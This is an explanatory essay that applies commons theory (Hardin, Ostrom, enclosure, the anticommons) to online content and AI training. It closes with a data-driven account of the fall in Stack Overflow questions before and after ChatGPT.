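# The tragedy of the commons applied to AI and the internet

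## What a commons is and how one can fail

The tragedy of the commons is a theory of how people ruin something they share. Each person who takes more keeps all of the gain, while everyone who uses the resource shares the damage, so each has reason to keep taking even when all of them would be better off if everyone held back. The ecologist Garrett Hardin named the idea in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which people who shared a pasture, a forest or a canal had avoided this outcome, some for centuries, by making their own rules.

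The theory now appears in arguments about the internet. People write encyclopedia articles, answer programming questions and argue about politics on websites that anyone can read, while private companies host that writing, copy it to train AI models, or sell it. Some critics compare this to overgrazing and others to the seizure of common land. The two problems have different remedies, and whether either comparison fits depends first on what kind of good the writing is.

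### Four kinds of goods

A good is *rival*, or subtractable, when one person's use leaves less for others. Fish are rival because a fish caught by one boat can't be caught by another, whereas a weather forecast can serve a million listeners as well as one. A good is *excludable* when it is practical to keep people from using it. A theatre can admit only people with tickets, but an ocean is hard to close off. Both properties come in degrees, but treating each as either present or absent gives four kinds of goods.

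| | Easy to keep people out | Hard to keep people out |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private goods: food, clothing, cars | Common-pool resources: fisheries, forests, groundwater |
| **Not rival** | Club goods: theatres, private clubs, subscriptions | Public goods: national defence, knowledge, weather forecasts |

Mid-century economists worked mostly with two of these categories, private goods for markets to supply and public goods for governments. A common-pool resource fits neither arrangement well because it is hard to exclude people from it, as with national defence, and it can run out, as bread can.

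The table classifies resources regardless of who owns them. A lake is a common-pool resource whether it belongs to a state, a company, a village or nobody. Under *open access*, anyone may take from a resource and no rules apply. A *commons*, in Ostrom's sense, is a shared resource together with the community and the rules that govern it. A good can also move from one category to another. A newspaper that puts its articles behind a paywall turns a public good into a club good, though the articles are no more rival than before.

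### Hardin's pasture

Hardin took the pasture example from William Forster Lloyd, an English economist who published a pamphlet on population in 1833. Lloyd asked why the cattle on English commons were "so puny and stunted" (quoted by Econlib, an economics reference site) and why the ground there was so much barer than in the adjoining enclosed fields. In Hardin's version, the pasture is open to all, and each herdsman considers whether to add one more animal. He would keep all the proceeds from selling it, a gain of nearly +1, but bear only a fraction of the −1 loss from overgrazing, because all the herdsmen share that loss. Hardin concluded that "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all" because every herdsman reasons this way and adds more animals.

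Suppose nine herders share a pasture on which each animal is worth 100 minus the total number of animals. One animal alone is worth 99, but with 100 animals the grass is so thin that none is worth anything. The herders as a group do best with 50 animals, which are worth 50 × 50 = 2,500 in total. A herd of 40 is worth 40 × 60 = 2,400, and a herd of 60 is worth 60 × 40 = 2,400.

If the nine herders divide those 50 animals as evenly as they can, five herders keep six animals each and four keep five. A herder with five animals has 5 × 50 = 250. If that herder adds a sixth, the pasture holds 51, each animal is worth 49, and the herder has 6 × 49 = 294, a gain of 44. The other eight herders own 45 animals, each now worth 1 less, so together they lose 45, and the group as a whole loses 1.

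Every herder can make the same calculation, so the herds grow until nobody gains by adding or removing an animal. Suppose the other eight herders keep 80 animals between them. The ninth gets 9 × 11 = 99 from nine animals, 10 × 10 = 100 from ten, and 11 × 9 = 99 from eleven, so ten is the best choice. A herder does best by subtracting the others' animals from 100 and keeping half the remainder. If all nine keep the same number x, then x = (100 − 8x) / 2, and x = 10. The pasture ends up with 90 animals worth 10 each, or 900 in all. Each herder gets 100, while an equal share of the best possible total would be about 278. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium because no herder can gain by changing only their own herd, even though all nine could gain by reducing their herds together.

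The herds on this pasture stop growing at 90 animals, although Hardin wrote that the system compels each herdsman to enlarge his herd "without limit". They stop because a herder's own animals eat the same thin grass as everyone else's. This restraint weakens as the number of herders grows. By the same formula, four herders settle at 80 animals worth 1,600 in all, nineteen at 95 worth 475, and ninety-nine at 99 worth 99. A single owner would stop at 50 and collect the full 2,500, which is most of the economic case for private property.

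Besides private property, Hardin's remedies were taxes and laws, which he described as "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". His example is the parking meter, which lets drivers stay all day but makes it expensive. On the pasture, a charge of about 44 per animal would bring the nine herders back to 50, because 44 is roughly the damage that one extra animal does to everybody else's. Hardin ruled out appeals to conscience, which he thought penalise those who respond to them and leave the commons to those who don't.

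Hardin's essay is mainly about population, not pastures, and it ends by calling on people to give up "the freedom to breed". *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (Williams, 2026) calls the tragedy "arguably a piece of propaganda masquerading as research" and notes that the Southern Poverty Law Center, a US civil rights organisation, classes Hardin as a white nationalist. That is good reason to distrust the essay's politics, but the arithmetic still holds if one grants the assumptions, which are the weak part of the argument. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz and Ostrom, 2002) points out that the logic depends on what one assumes about human motives, the rules in force and the resource itself.

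### Ostrom's correction

The nine herders never speak to one another, make rules or punish anyone. Ostrom objected that this describes open access, and that real shared pastures and fisheries are often nothing like it. Garrido-Merchán (2026) argues in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that the error is treating open access as if it were every form of shared ownership. Hardin later accepted that his title should have specified an unregulated commons.

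One of Ostrom's cases is the inshore fishery at Alanya, Turkey, where in the early 1970s about 100 fishers were fighting, sometimes violently, over the best spots. Members of the local cooperative spent a decade experimenting with a way to share them. Each September they now list every usable site, spaced so that one net does not block the fish bound for the next, and draw lots for starting sites. From September to January each boat moves one site east every day, and from January to May one site west, so everyone gets a turn at the good sites. Nobody has to pay inspectors, because a fisher whose turn it is at a productive site will be there at dawn and will notice anyone who has taken it.

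When Ostrom compared commons that had lasted, the specific rules differed so much from place to place that they could not explain the success. What the cases shared was more general, and she set it out as eight design principles:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. In Törbel, a Swiss village whose residents formed an association in 1483 to regulate their alpine pasture, an outsider who bought land acquired no right to the shared grazing.
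2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who take more also contribute more. Alicante, in Spain, has had a storage dam since 1594 and auctions its water. Valencia long had no such storage, so there the water goes with the land and farmers take turns. In both places the farmers who receive the most water pay the most in fees.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them. All citizens of Törbel vote on the village statutes.
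4. The people who check on the users are users themselves or answer to them. In Valencia the farmer who is next in line waits by the canal and watches the neighbour irrigate.
5. Penalties start small and rise. Guards in Japanese mountain villages settled an occasional breach of the forest rules for some cash and sake. Serious offenders could lose their equipment and horses, and a village could in the end banish them.
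6. Disputes get a quick and cheap hearing. Valencia's water court meets on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral, without lawyers, and rules on the spot.
7. The government lets users organise. Ostrom's evidence here includes what happens otherwise: when states such as Nepal and Niger nationalised village forests, they hired too few foresters and paid them so badly that bribes became common, and forests that villagers had restricted turned into open access.
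8. Larger systems are built up in layers. Nine irrigation associations on the Bacarra-Vintar River in the Philippines each run their own affairs, and a federation of all nine rebuilds the shared dam whenever the river destroys it, in some years three or four times.

The fourth and fifth principles explain why people keep to the rules when they could gain by cheating. On Ostrom's account, each user is willing to comply so long as most others do, and monitoring lets users see whether that is the case. A light fine for a first offence shows the offender that others get caught too, without alienating someone who broke the rules in one desperate week. Records from medieval Castellón, another irrigated district in Spain, suggest how well this can work. Fines there were a few pennies at most, yet Ostrom estimates that farmers had about 25,000 opportunities a year to take water illegally, against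 some 200 recorded thefts, a rate of 0.8 percent. The guards surely missed some, but even at four times that rate, farmers would have waited their turn nearly every time.

This evidence has limits. Ostrom chose these cases because they had endured, called the list of principles speculative, and declined to say that any of them was necessary. The communities she studied ranged from 50 to 15,000 people who depended heavily on the resource, and in the long-lived cases they expected their grandchildren to live beside one another. A website with millions of anonymous visitors has few of these features. In *Reformulating the Commons*, Ostrom also grants that Hardin's model describes the problem where nobody holds property rights and users act independently, and gives tropical deforestation and the collapse of the California sardine fishery as examples.

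### Two enclosures

If commons can last, England's must have disappeared for some reason other than overgrazing. A local lord owned the common land, but members of the community had the right to graze animals, gather firewood and farm on a small scale there. Enclosure turned that land into private property, usually under a single landholder, with or without a fence. James Boyle's *The Public Domain* (2008) dates the process from the fifteenth century to the nineteenth, while Williams dates it from about 1600 to 1800. Wealthy landowners drove enclosure and ended up with most of the land. The commoners generally lost their rights, and many of the people displaced became factory workers.

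People called enclosure theft while it was happening. In an anonymous rhyme that Boyle reprints, the law jails whoever steals a goose from the common but spares the villain who "steals the common from off the goose". In the sixteenth century Thomas More accused landlords of driving farmers off the land and into crime by turning ploughland into sheep pasture. Boyle cites the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who called enclosure "a revolution of the rich against the poor", and Williams cites the historian E. P. Thompson, who called it class robbery. Williams sides with them but concedes that commoners had been desperately poor beforehand and that some villages agreed to enclosure in the hope of gains, which sometimes came.

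Defenders of enclosure argue that it fed people, a case Boyle presents in full before questioning it. In their view, no lord would drain a common or plan its crop rotation knowing that others could reap the benefit. A single owner could invest, limit grazing and raise yields, producing more grain and wool, so that in the long run fewer people starved. Economic historians once took this for granted, but more recent work has cast doubt on it, partly because some scholars now think the commons were better run than the defenders of enclosure allowed.

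The pasture shows why that last point matters so much. If the nine herders had been managing badly, with 90 animals, an owner who took over and cut the herd to 50 would raise its worth from 900 to 2,500. The owner could pay each of the other eight the 100 they used to make and still keep 1,700. If the nine had already agreed to stop at 50, the same change of ownership would add nothing to output and would move about 2,200 from eight families to one. Knowing how well commoners governed their land would therefore largely settle the argument about output. It would do much less to settle the charge of theft, because even in the first case the owner might choose not to compensate the other eight.

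Boyle's subject is what he calls the second enclosure movement, the spread of intellectual property over things that used to be common or outside the market. His examples include patents on genes and business methods, new European rights over databases, and US legal protection for the digital locks on copyrighted works. In the California case *Moore v. Regents of the University of California*, the court ruled that a patient had no property rights in the cells that doctors had taken from his spleen, while the doctors had a patent on the cell line they had made from them. The court reasoned that giving the patient property rights would hinder research, whereas the doctors' patent was treated as an incentive for it.

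Boyle gives two reasons to doubt that the old argument for enclosure applies to information. First, information is generally non-rival, so there is usually no overuse for enclosure to prevent, though how far that holds for digital systems is a separate question. Second, people make new information out of old. A patent or copyright rewards one maker but makes raw material more expensive for the next, so stronger rights can slow invention as well as encourage it. Williams, who argues that AI could bring about an enclosure of the scientific literature, is less critical of this earlier wave of enclosure, because it is less clear that it destroyed anyone's way of life and it may have helped some writers and artists earn a living.

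### Five failures

Hardin's essay grouped several kinds of problems under one word, "tragedy". It helps to distinguish five of them, because solving one can cause another.

The pasture fails through overuse, when its users take more than it can bear. The remedy is to limit use through a charge, a single owner or a quota that the users set themselves. Under Törbel's quota, which dates from 1517, no one may send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed through the winter.

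A resource can also decline because too few people contribute to it or maintain it. This problem, called undersupply, is the usual worry about information. If anyone can copy a song or a drug formula for free, its maker may be unable to charge for it, and fewer people will make new ones. Copyrights and patents address this by giving the maker a temporary monopoly. Public funding is another solution. A third is to require people to do the work, as the Philippine irrigators do. In 1980 the federation's working members owed an average of 39 days of unpaid work a year, which was often hard and sometimes dangerous. They turned up for about 94 percent of those days and owed a fine when they didn't.

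Pollution harms a commons through what people put in rather than what they take out. Hardin observed that the incentive is the same as on the pasture, because a factory owner's share of the damage from dumping waste is smaller than the cost of treating it. He also saw that private property, his cure for overuse, makes pollution worse, since the owner of a riverbank is apt to think he has a right to muddy the water. His remedy was laws or taxes that make treating waste cheaper than dumping it. A knowledge commons is information that a community produces, maintains and shares under rules. Poor or false contributions pollute it, and the corresponding remedy is to check what goes in, for example through peer review.

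Enclosure can happen even to a healthy commons. The resource survives and may become more productive, but a private owner controls it, and the people who relied on it need permission to use it. A legal right that keeps the resource shared protects against this, and property law can provide one. Williams notes that the GNU General Public License does so for software, by letting anyone use and alter a program on condition that derivative works carry the same licence. Where enclosure has already happened, the choices are compensation, regulated access or public ownership.

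The last failure comes from too many owners. Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg, whom Boyle cites, called it the tragedy of the anticommons. When many people hold rights over the parts that a new invention needs, any one of them can block it, and the cost of bargaining with all of them may stop it. Even if nobody refuses, the damage can be large. The pasture's numbers can also illustrate this case, where the problem is underuse instead of overuse. Suppose nine people each own a stretch of one road, and the number of travellers is 100 minus the total toll. If the owners set their tolls separately, each does best by charging 10, so the whole trip costs 90 and ten travellers pay 900 in total. A single tollbooth would charge 50, and fifty travellers would pay 2,500 in total. The remedy is to grant fewer such rights, or for the owners to pool them and sell one ticket for the whole road, which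 also leaves the travellers better off.

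## What counts as a commons in digital systems

The strongest objection to applying the tragedy of the commons to digital resources is that copying a text leaves the original intact. A thousand extra cows would strip a pasture bare, but an encyclopedia article is unchanged after a thousand companies download it. Thomas Jefferson made the same point when he wrote that anyone who gets an idea from him "receives instruction himself without lessening mine". The political philosopher Peter Levine quotes this line to show that ideas are pure public goods.

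The objection also undercuts Hardin's remedies. The charge on the pasture matched the damage an extra animal did to the other herds. An extra reader of an article does no damage to the other readers, so by the same reasoning the charge should be zero, and any higher price turns away people who would have benefited without harming anyone. Someone still has to be willing to write the article, but a shortage of writers is a problem of undersupply rather than overuse.

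### The comedy of the commons

Some shared resources become more valuable when more people use them. The legal scholar Carol Rose described them in "The Comedy of the Commons", a 1986 essay reprinted in her book *Property and Persuasion* (1994). She used "comedy" in the classical sense of a story that ends happily. Her main cases were roads and navigable waters, which nineteenth-century American courts tended to keep open to the public even though the law otherwise favoured private ownership. These routes carried trade, which benefits everyone more as more people take part. Rose thought that recreation and speech might work the same way.

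A question-and-answer forum is a plausible modern case. Suppose each member gets a benefit of 1 from every other member, since any of them might know something useful. With ten members, each gets 9 and the total is 90. An eleventh member would gain 10 and bring the other ten 1 each, raising the total to 110. An extra animal on the pasture, by contrast, lowered the value of everyone else's animals.

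The forum can still end up smaller than it should be. If joining takes effort worth 15, the eleventh person stays away because they would gain only 10, even though their joining would add 20 in total. A comedy of this kind is therefore prone to undersupply of a helpful activity, whereas the herders overdid a harmful one. It also depends on people taking part, since someone who reads without ever posting, or a program that copies the whole archive, adds nothing to the total.

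Rose thought that such resources still needed rules. Travellers followed rules, many of them customary in England, about which side of the road to keep to and when to give way, and sailors had to avoid disrupting fishing nets unnecessarily. The law also limited who could profit from the traffic. The public could gain a right to a narrow path by using it for long enough, but not to an open field by wandering across it. Rose attributes the difference to the owner's bargaining power. Travellers could go around a closed field, but the owner of an established route could hold out for a high price and so collect the value that travellers had created. Private toll roads were legal, but their owners had to admit everyone and could charge only enough to repay the investment at a reasonable rate.

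In *Romans, Roads* (2003), Rose argued that the case for public access should be stronger for ideas than for land, because the main argument against sharing land, the danger of waste, is much weaker for ideas. She was less certain how open access affects the people who produce ideas. According to *Carol Rose on Surprising Commons* (2015), a summary of her later work, it may undermine creative effort or, "in a happy surprise", enhance it.

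### What can run out

One reply to the objection is that a digital resource consists of more than its content. *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (2003), by the librarian Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom, makes this argument and divides information into three parts. An idea is the knowledge itself, and one person's use of it takes nothing from anyone else. An artifact is something that expresses ideas, such as a book or a web page. Readers have to take turns with a printed book, but many can open a digital file at once. A facility, such as a library or the internet, stores artifacts and makes them available. Facilities have limited capacity and deteriorate without upkeep, and Hess and Ostrom list libraries alongside irrigation systems as common-pool resources. Garrido-Merchán recounts that their 2007 book extended the point to the labour of curating information and maintaining its quality,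 which can also run short.

A facility usually becomes rival only when it is crowded. For example, suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests a second and gets 600 from human readers. A crawler, a program that automatically visits and copies web pages, can add 300 requests a second without slowing anybody down. If it adds 500, the server falls behind by 100 requests every second, and after a minute 6,000 are waiting.

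Nobody can use up digital content by reading or copying it, but traffic can overload the server that hosts it. Unlike an overgrazed pasture, the server recovers within minutes once traffic drops, and its operator can buy another. Overuse therefore tends to raise the operator's costs, and the dispute is over who should pay them. Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025) complain in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* that AI developers treat the commons as something they can exploit for free, while the organisations that host it pay for the traffic. A host can also reduce the load without restricting what anyone may read or reuse, by slowing down crawlers or offering all the content in a single file. Volunteers' time is harder to replace than server capacity, because a host can't buy more of it.

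### Definitions that disagree

In *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (2023), Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, define commons as resources that are both rival and non-excludable, which puts the digital commons in Ostrom's category. Their examples include wikis, public software repositories, Reddit and *The Guardian*'s news site, along with the cables, standards bodies and open-source software that keep the internet running.

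The definition fits few of the examples. A news article is not rival, and *The Guardian* could put its articles behind a paywall. Huang and Siddarth also refer to "non-rivalrous digital goods". The websites on their list are all fairly open at the moment, but that is often the owner's choice and not a property of the good. Their warnings hold up better than the definition. They fear that AI models will fill the web with poor material, and that people will stop visiting and contributing to the sites the models learned from. The first is pollution and the second is undersupply, and a resource can suffer from either without being rival.

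*Digital commons* (Dulong de Rosnay and Stalder, 2020) puts much less weight on the kind of good. It accepts that digital content faces no danger of overuse, and holds that "it is the shared management that makes a resource a commons". On this view, a folder of freely copyable files is not a commons by itself. The commons also includes the work of writing, correcting and preserving the files, and the rules people follow in doing it. Much of this work is peer production, in which many people make something together without direction from a firm or from prices. The paper also requires that everyone be able to use the result and build on it. Because extra users do no harm, the community can have a loose boundary, and anyone who follows the licence counts as a member.

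Lawyers have often used "commons" in another sense. Lawrence Lessig described the commons as whatever everyone can enjoy without permission, and Jessica Litman equated it with the public domain, the works that copyright does not cover. Hess and Ostrom quote both and object that this legal literature took no account of the research on how actual commons work.

Whether something counts as a commons depends on the definition. Törbel's alpine pasture is a model commons for Ostrom but not a commons under Lessig's definition, because an outsider needs permission to graze there. A novel that is out of copyright is a commons for Litman, whereas Dulong de Rosnay and Stalder call the public domain a separate source on which commons can draw. Yet both co-authored the paper by Noroozian and colleagues, which counts public-domain works as part of the digital commons. *The Guardian* is on Huang and Siddarth's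 list but fails the test of shared management, because its readers don't run it. A patent pool, in which companies license their inventions through a common fund of rights, counts as a commons in The Wealth of the Commons' *Constructing Commons in the Cultural Environment*, although every patent in it is private property.

Defining a commons by its governance distinguishes Törbel's pasture from Hardin's, which defining it by the type of good cannot do because both are grazing land. But if only well-managed resources count as commons, no commons can fail, and harm to unmanaged resources is left out of the discussion. It is safer to ask separately whether people govern a resource together and whether it can run out. Garrido-Merchán combines the two questions, arguing that collective decision-making makes something a commons, while rivalry affects how hard it is to sustain.

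### Five layers

Hess and Ostrom divide information resources into ideas and artifacts, which are both content, and facilities, which are infrastructure. People arguing about the internet often don't separate content and infrastructure from contributors' labour, readers' attention and the power to set rules.

| Layer | Is it rival? | Is it excludable? |
|---|---|---|
| Content, such as articles, answers and code | No | Easily behind a login, hardly at all once copies circulate |
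| Infrastructure, such as servers and bandwidth | Yes, once crowded | Yes, if the operator can identify the visitor |
| Contributors' labour | Yes, an hour spent on one task is gone for the others | Partly, since volunteers can refuse work but an open project lets anyone add to the pile |
| Readers' attention | Yes | Partly, since filters stop some messages but miss others |
| Power to set rules | Yes, as a site can follow only one policy on a question at a time | Yes, through ownership, passwords or voting rights |

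An AI developer can be right that the articles it copied are still there even when the host is right to complain about the cost of serving them, because the first point concerns the content and the second concerns the infrastructure.

Attention is the layer that most resembles Hardin's pasture. Suppose someone sends an advertisement to a million people, and each spends two seconds deleting it. Together they lose about 556 hours, while the sender loses almost nothing and may gain a few customers. Every other advertiser can make the same calculation, so an inbox without filters fills up. The problem is worse because messages are easy to copy, so the ease of copying in one layer leads to overuse of another. Labour can be overused in a similar way. A project that makes it easier to submit work may get more submissions, which somebody then has to review.

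### Four questions

The layers and the definitions suggest a short test:

1. What do people share?
2. What do they use up?
3. Who can shut others out?
4. Who can change the rules?

The third question is what an owner can do, since a site that is open today may close. For the fourth, Hess and Ostrom offer a finer scale that divides ownership of a resource into five rights: to enter it, take things from it, manage it, decide who else may use it, and sell those last two rights. Members of most common-property systems hold all but the right to sell. In field studies, these four rights were enough for people to invest in a resource and use it sustainably.

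A novel that is out of copyright is a public good under open access. Reading the text does not use it up, though a library's printed copy serves one borrower at a time. Nobody can shut others out of the text, but a library can restrict its own scan, and Dulong de Rosnay and Stalder report that some libraries do so through the terms of use on their websites. No community manages the text or needs to, because there is no tragedy of the commons to prevent.

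Reading an encyclopedia written by volunteers doesn't use up its text, but it does use servers and depends on editors' time. The editors can block a vandal, but a free licence prevents anyone from withdrawing the text from readers who already have it. Editors make many of the rules, often alongside a foundation that handles money, technology and legal matters. Dulong de Rosnay and Stalder find this combination of community and foundation in most large digital commons. The encyclopedia is a commons under their definition, and its servers and editors' time can run short in the way that Hess and Ostrom describe.

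The members of a company's forum also share what they write and use up one another's time, but the forum differs on the last two questions. The company can shut out anyone, including the people who wrote the answers. Volunteer moderators may manage one section of the site, but the company controls access to the whole site and can sell it. Hess and Ostrom class a modern corporation as a common-property regime, but it is a commons of its shareholders, who need not be the people who write on the forum or rely on it.

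A commercial chatbot is further from a commons. Its users normally don't see one another's conversations, so they share access to a service and little else. They use up computing capacity, which Garrido-Merchán calls the most clearly rival of the resources behind AI. The developer makes the rules and can close any account. If the developer published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, it could no longer shut people out of that version, but those people would still have no say over the next one.

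The data used to train the chatbot is harder to classify. In *Digital Common Knowledge*, Prem (2024) examines the datasets used for ChatGPT and Google Search using commons activist David Bollier's definition of a commons as a resource, a community and a set of rules. Training data is clearly a resource, and many communities produced parts of it. But the millions of people who wrote it never formed one group that could set terms for its use, so the dataset as a whole looks more like a collection taken from many commons, and from many places that were never commons, than a commons itself. Huang and Siddarth count both the training data and the models' output as part of the knowledge commons. This broader view is useful for tracing where knowledge comes from and where it goes, but it leaves open who governs it.

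### A commons on private ground

A platform can host a commons without being one, because different people can hold rights over different layers. In Hess and Ostrom's example of groundwater, where courts have divided up an underground basin, each user typically owns a share of the water that flows out, but no single owner holds the basin. On a company's forum, by contrast, the company owns the place that holds the posts, while members may keep the copyright in their posts or license them to everyone. Volunteers can still write rules, remove bad posts and warn people before banning them, as the lasting communities Ostrom studied did. But they lack the protection of her seventh principle, since the company can overrule them.

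The legal scholar Henry Smith used the term *semicommons* for medieval open fields, where villagers grew crops on private strips and grazed their animals together on the same land. *Revisiting the Information Semicommons* (Heverly, 2019) applies the idea to information and identifies its hallmark as private and common uses that help each other. An online forum can work this way, since its members get free hosting and the company that owns it gets visitors to whom it can show advertisements. In the open fields, each family's strips were scattered, which Smith explained as a way to limit strategic behaviour by private users. A platform lacks this safeguard because one owner controls all of it.

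The media scholar Mark Andrejevic calls such places digital enclosures. In *Surveillance in the Digital Enclosure* (2007), he describes interactive spaces that admit only people who "freely" (his quotation marks) submit to detailed monitoring. One example was a plan to fund free wireless internet in San Francisco with advertising based on users' locations. In an essay for the National Communication Association, he argued that people who built MySpace pages or uploaded YouTube videos were producing both content and marketing data for the sites' owners. Boyle's second enclosure restricts content through intellectual property, whereas in Andrejevic's version the content may remain free for anyone to read, but a company controls the place where people meet and keeps the record of what they do there.

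The comparison with English land is imperfect because commoners lost grazing they already had, while users of a new website gain something they did not have. The two cases are more alike once people depend on the site and the owner can change the terms of access. Andrejevic (2009), in *Privacy, Exploitation, and the Digital Enclosure*, therefore argues that regulators should consider the unequal power behind those terms, not only privacy and consumer choice.

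That power depends partly on how easily people can leave. Dulong de Rosnay and Stalder note that some open-source projects call their founder a "benevolent dictator", but that the founder has little real power because contributors are volunteers and nobody has exclusive control of the code. Leaving a forum may be harder, even if members can copy every post. Suppose the forum in the earlier example grows to 1,000 members, so each benefits from the contributions of 999 others. If 50 of them move to a new site with a complete copy of the archive, each has only 49 others contributing there. All 1,000 might prefer the new site if they could move together, but the first to leave would lose contact with most of the people who made the forum useful.

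## Stack Overflow and the fall in public questions

Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer website for programmers. Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky, programmers with popular blogs, opened it in 2008 as a free alternative to Experts Exchange. Experts Exchange charged readers about twenty dollars a month for answers that other programmers had written for free, according to the essay *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*.

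Anyone can read everything on Stack Overflow. A user posts a question, volunteers answer it, and other users vote on the answers, so a good answer rises to the top even if it arrives late. Votes earn the author reputation points, which bring powers such as editing other people's posts or voting to close a question. Volunteer moderators handle the harder disputes.

Stack Overflow posts carry a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt them, even commercially, if they credit the author and share the result on the same terms. For years the company also published data dumps, complete copies of the public posts that anyone could download. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, puts the archive at roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers. The investment group Prosus bought the company in 2021 for $1.8 billion. It owns the site, but it can't revoke the public's right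 under the licence to reuse posts already published there.

### Counting the questions

Stack Overflow users posted about 207,000 questions in March 2014, the site's busiest month, and 969 in September 2026. The September figure comes from KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), a German article based on the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for searching the site's database. Users had posted another 808 questions by October 24, a pace of about 1,000 for the month.

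Published figures for the same month often differ, even when they come from this tool. PPC Land used results from early August 2026 and KIberblick used results from late October.

| Month | PPC Land | KIberblick |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 207,204 | 207,169 |
| December 2024 | 17,938 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 3,314 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,076 | 1,705 |
| July 2026 | 1,442 | 1,175 |

The counts differ partly because the usual query leaves out deleted questions. A month's total therefore shrinks as authors and moderators delete posts, which fits the lower October figures for July 2026 and for the two oldest months. Deletions can't explain why the later counts for December 2025 and June 2026 are higher, and the reason is unclear. These differences affect the recent trend, since PPC Land's figures show questions rising by a third between June and July while KIberblick's show them falling.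 Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gives a third figure for December 2025, 3,862.

In early January 2026, Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026) put the monthly total much lower, at about 300. That figure probably covered only the first few days of January, because a month with PPC Land's total of 2,910 questions would have had about 300 after three days. The blogger jpluimers (2026), in *Stack Overflow's forum is dead thanks to AI*, gives a query that includes deleted questions, which better measures how many people tried to ask. By any of these counts, questions have fallen by about 99 percent since 2014.

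### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow, counting both questions and answers, had already fallen from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. Within six months of the release they fell to 40,000, a drop that would have taken nearly three years at the earlier rate.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites where ChatGPT should have had less effect, to estimate how much of the drop ChatGPT caused. Two were for mathematics, one at university level and one for research, because the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at the subject. The other two were the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China.

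Their method, difference-in-differences, uses the change on the comparison sites to estimate what would have happened on Stack Overflow anyway. Suppose Stack Overflow falls to 67 percent of its earlier level while the comparison sites fall to 89 percent of theirs. Dividing 0.67 by 0.89 gives about 0.75, so Stack Overflow has fallen about 25 percent relative to the other sites, compared with a raw fall of 33 percent.

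The researchers applied this to weekly data from January 2022 to May 2023 with the equation

log(posts) = site effect + week effect + β × treated + error.

The site effect accounts for some sites always being busier than others, and the week effect accounts for holidays and other events that affect all sites. "Treated" equals 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so β measures the difference that remains after these adjustments. The estimate was −0.163, and because e^−0.163 is about 0.85, Stack Overflow had on average 15 percent fewer posts than the comparison predicted. Separate estimates for each week show the gap widening to about 25 percent by the end of April 2023 and then levelling off.

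This reasoning holds only if posting on the sites would have followed parallel trends without ChatGPT. The trends were similar before its release, and the result held when the researchers allowed each site its own trend. Some Russian and Chinese programmers were using ChatGPT through VPNs, so the comparison sites probably lost posts too, and the researchers treat 25 percent as a minimum. For questions alone, the average fall was 10 percent, and that estimate was statistically less certain.

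The loss would matter little if ChatGPT had replaced only bad questions, but votes give no sign that it did. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues scored each post by its upvotes minus its downvotes five weeks after it appeared. The share of questions with negative scores did not fall. Good questions briefly became slightly more common, mostly in place of neutral ones, and the mix of good and bad answers stayed the same. Votes are a crude measure, since they can't show whether the remaining questions had become harder.

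The pattern across programming languages also suggests that ChatGPT contributed to the fall. Posts about Python and JavaScript fell more than average. In general, posts fell more for languages with more projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, where a model has more code to learn from. Posts about CUDA, Nvidia's system for running computations on graphics chips, may have increased as more people began working on AI.

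The researchers ended the comparison in May 2023. AI models soon became available in Russia and China and improved at mathematics, so the other sites could no longer be used to estimate what would have happened without them. The estimate covers only the start of the fall. By KIberblick's count, Stack Overflow received 109,120 questions in November 2022. If questions had fallen by about a third by May 2023, as posts had, then roughly two thirds of the decline from 109,120 to 969 came after the comparison ended.

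### The decline before ChatGPT

The number of questions in November 2022 was already 47 percent below the 2014 peak. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On* dates the sustained decline from March 2018, while The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* dates it from around June 2020. Annual totals fit either date, because questions fell in 2018 and 2019, recovered somewhat in the first year of the pandemic and then fell again.

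Many users blame the moderation for the decline. Atwood and Spolsky wanted each question to be like an encyclopedia entry that would still help people ten years later, so duplicates added little. A newcomer's question might be closed within minutes as a duplicate of an eight-year-old thread that didn't quite address the problem. In one sample of 968 posts by new users that PPC Land cites, 49 percent were closed, received no response or got unexplained negative votes. The company acknowledged the problem in 2018, when the executive Jay Hanlon wrote that too many people found the site "a hostile or elitist place".

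The same rules had produced the archive that people valued, and some explanations for the decline reflect less badly on the site. jpluimers points out that people had already asked many of the fundamental questions, that few new programming languages had become popular, and that discussions had moved to GitHub. If so, part of the fall before 2022 happened because the site already covered much of what people needed to ask.

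Moderators went on strike in June 2023 after the company privately told them to stop flagging AI-generated posts. They said nobody had consulted them about the policy. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On* summarises a 2025 paper by Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, who read 2,070 messages about the strike and interviewed 14 people. They concluded that the strike was caused by years of declining governance, as the company went from discussing decisions with the community to announcing them. In Ostrom's terms, the people affected by the rules had lost their part in changing them.

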